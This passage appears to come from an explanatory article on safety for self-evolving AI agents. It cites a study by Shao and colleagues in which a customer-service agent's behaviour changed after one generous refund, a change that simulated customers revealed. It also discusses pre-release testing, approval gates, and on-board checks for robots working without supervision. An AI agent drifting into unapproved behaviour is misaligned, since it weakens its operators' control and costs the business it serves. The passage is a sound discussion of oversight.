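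Some dangers may also be hard to find without letting agents evolve. In the customer-service agent's first 50 rounds, there was no sign that one generous refund would change its behaviour. But Shao and colleagues discovered this using simulated customers, which fits the demand that safety work come before deployment. A developer could let agents evolve freely in a closed environment and release only versions that have passed separate tests.

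Adaptation is slower when each improvement has to wait for approval. Waiting may be acceptable for an office assistant, but it is much harder for the robots Haasdijk had in mind, which would work in space, in deep mines or under the sea, where people cannot supervise them. Those robots would have to carry their tests and an earlier working controller on board.
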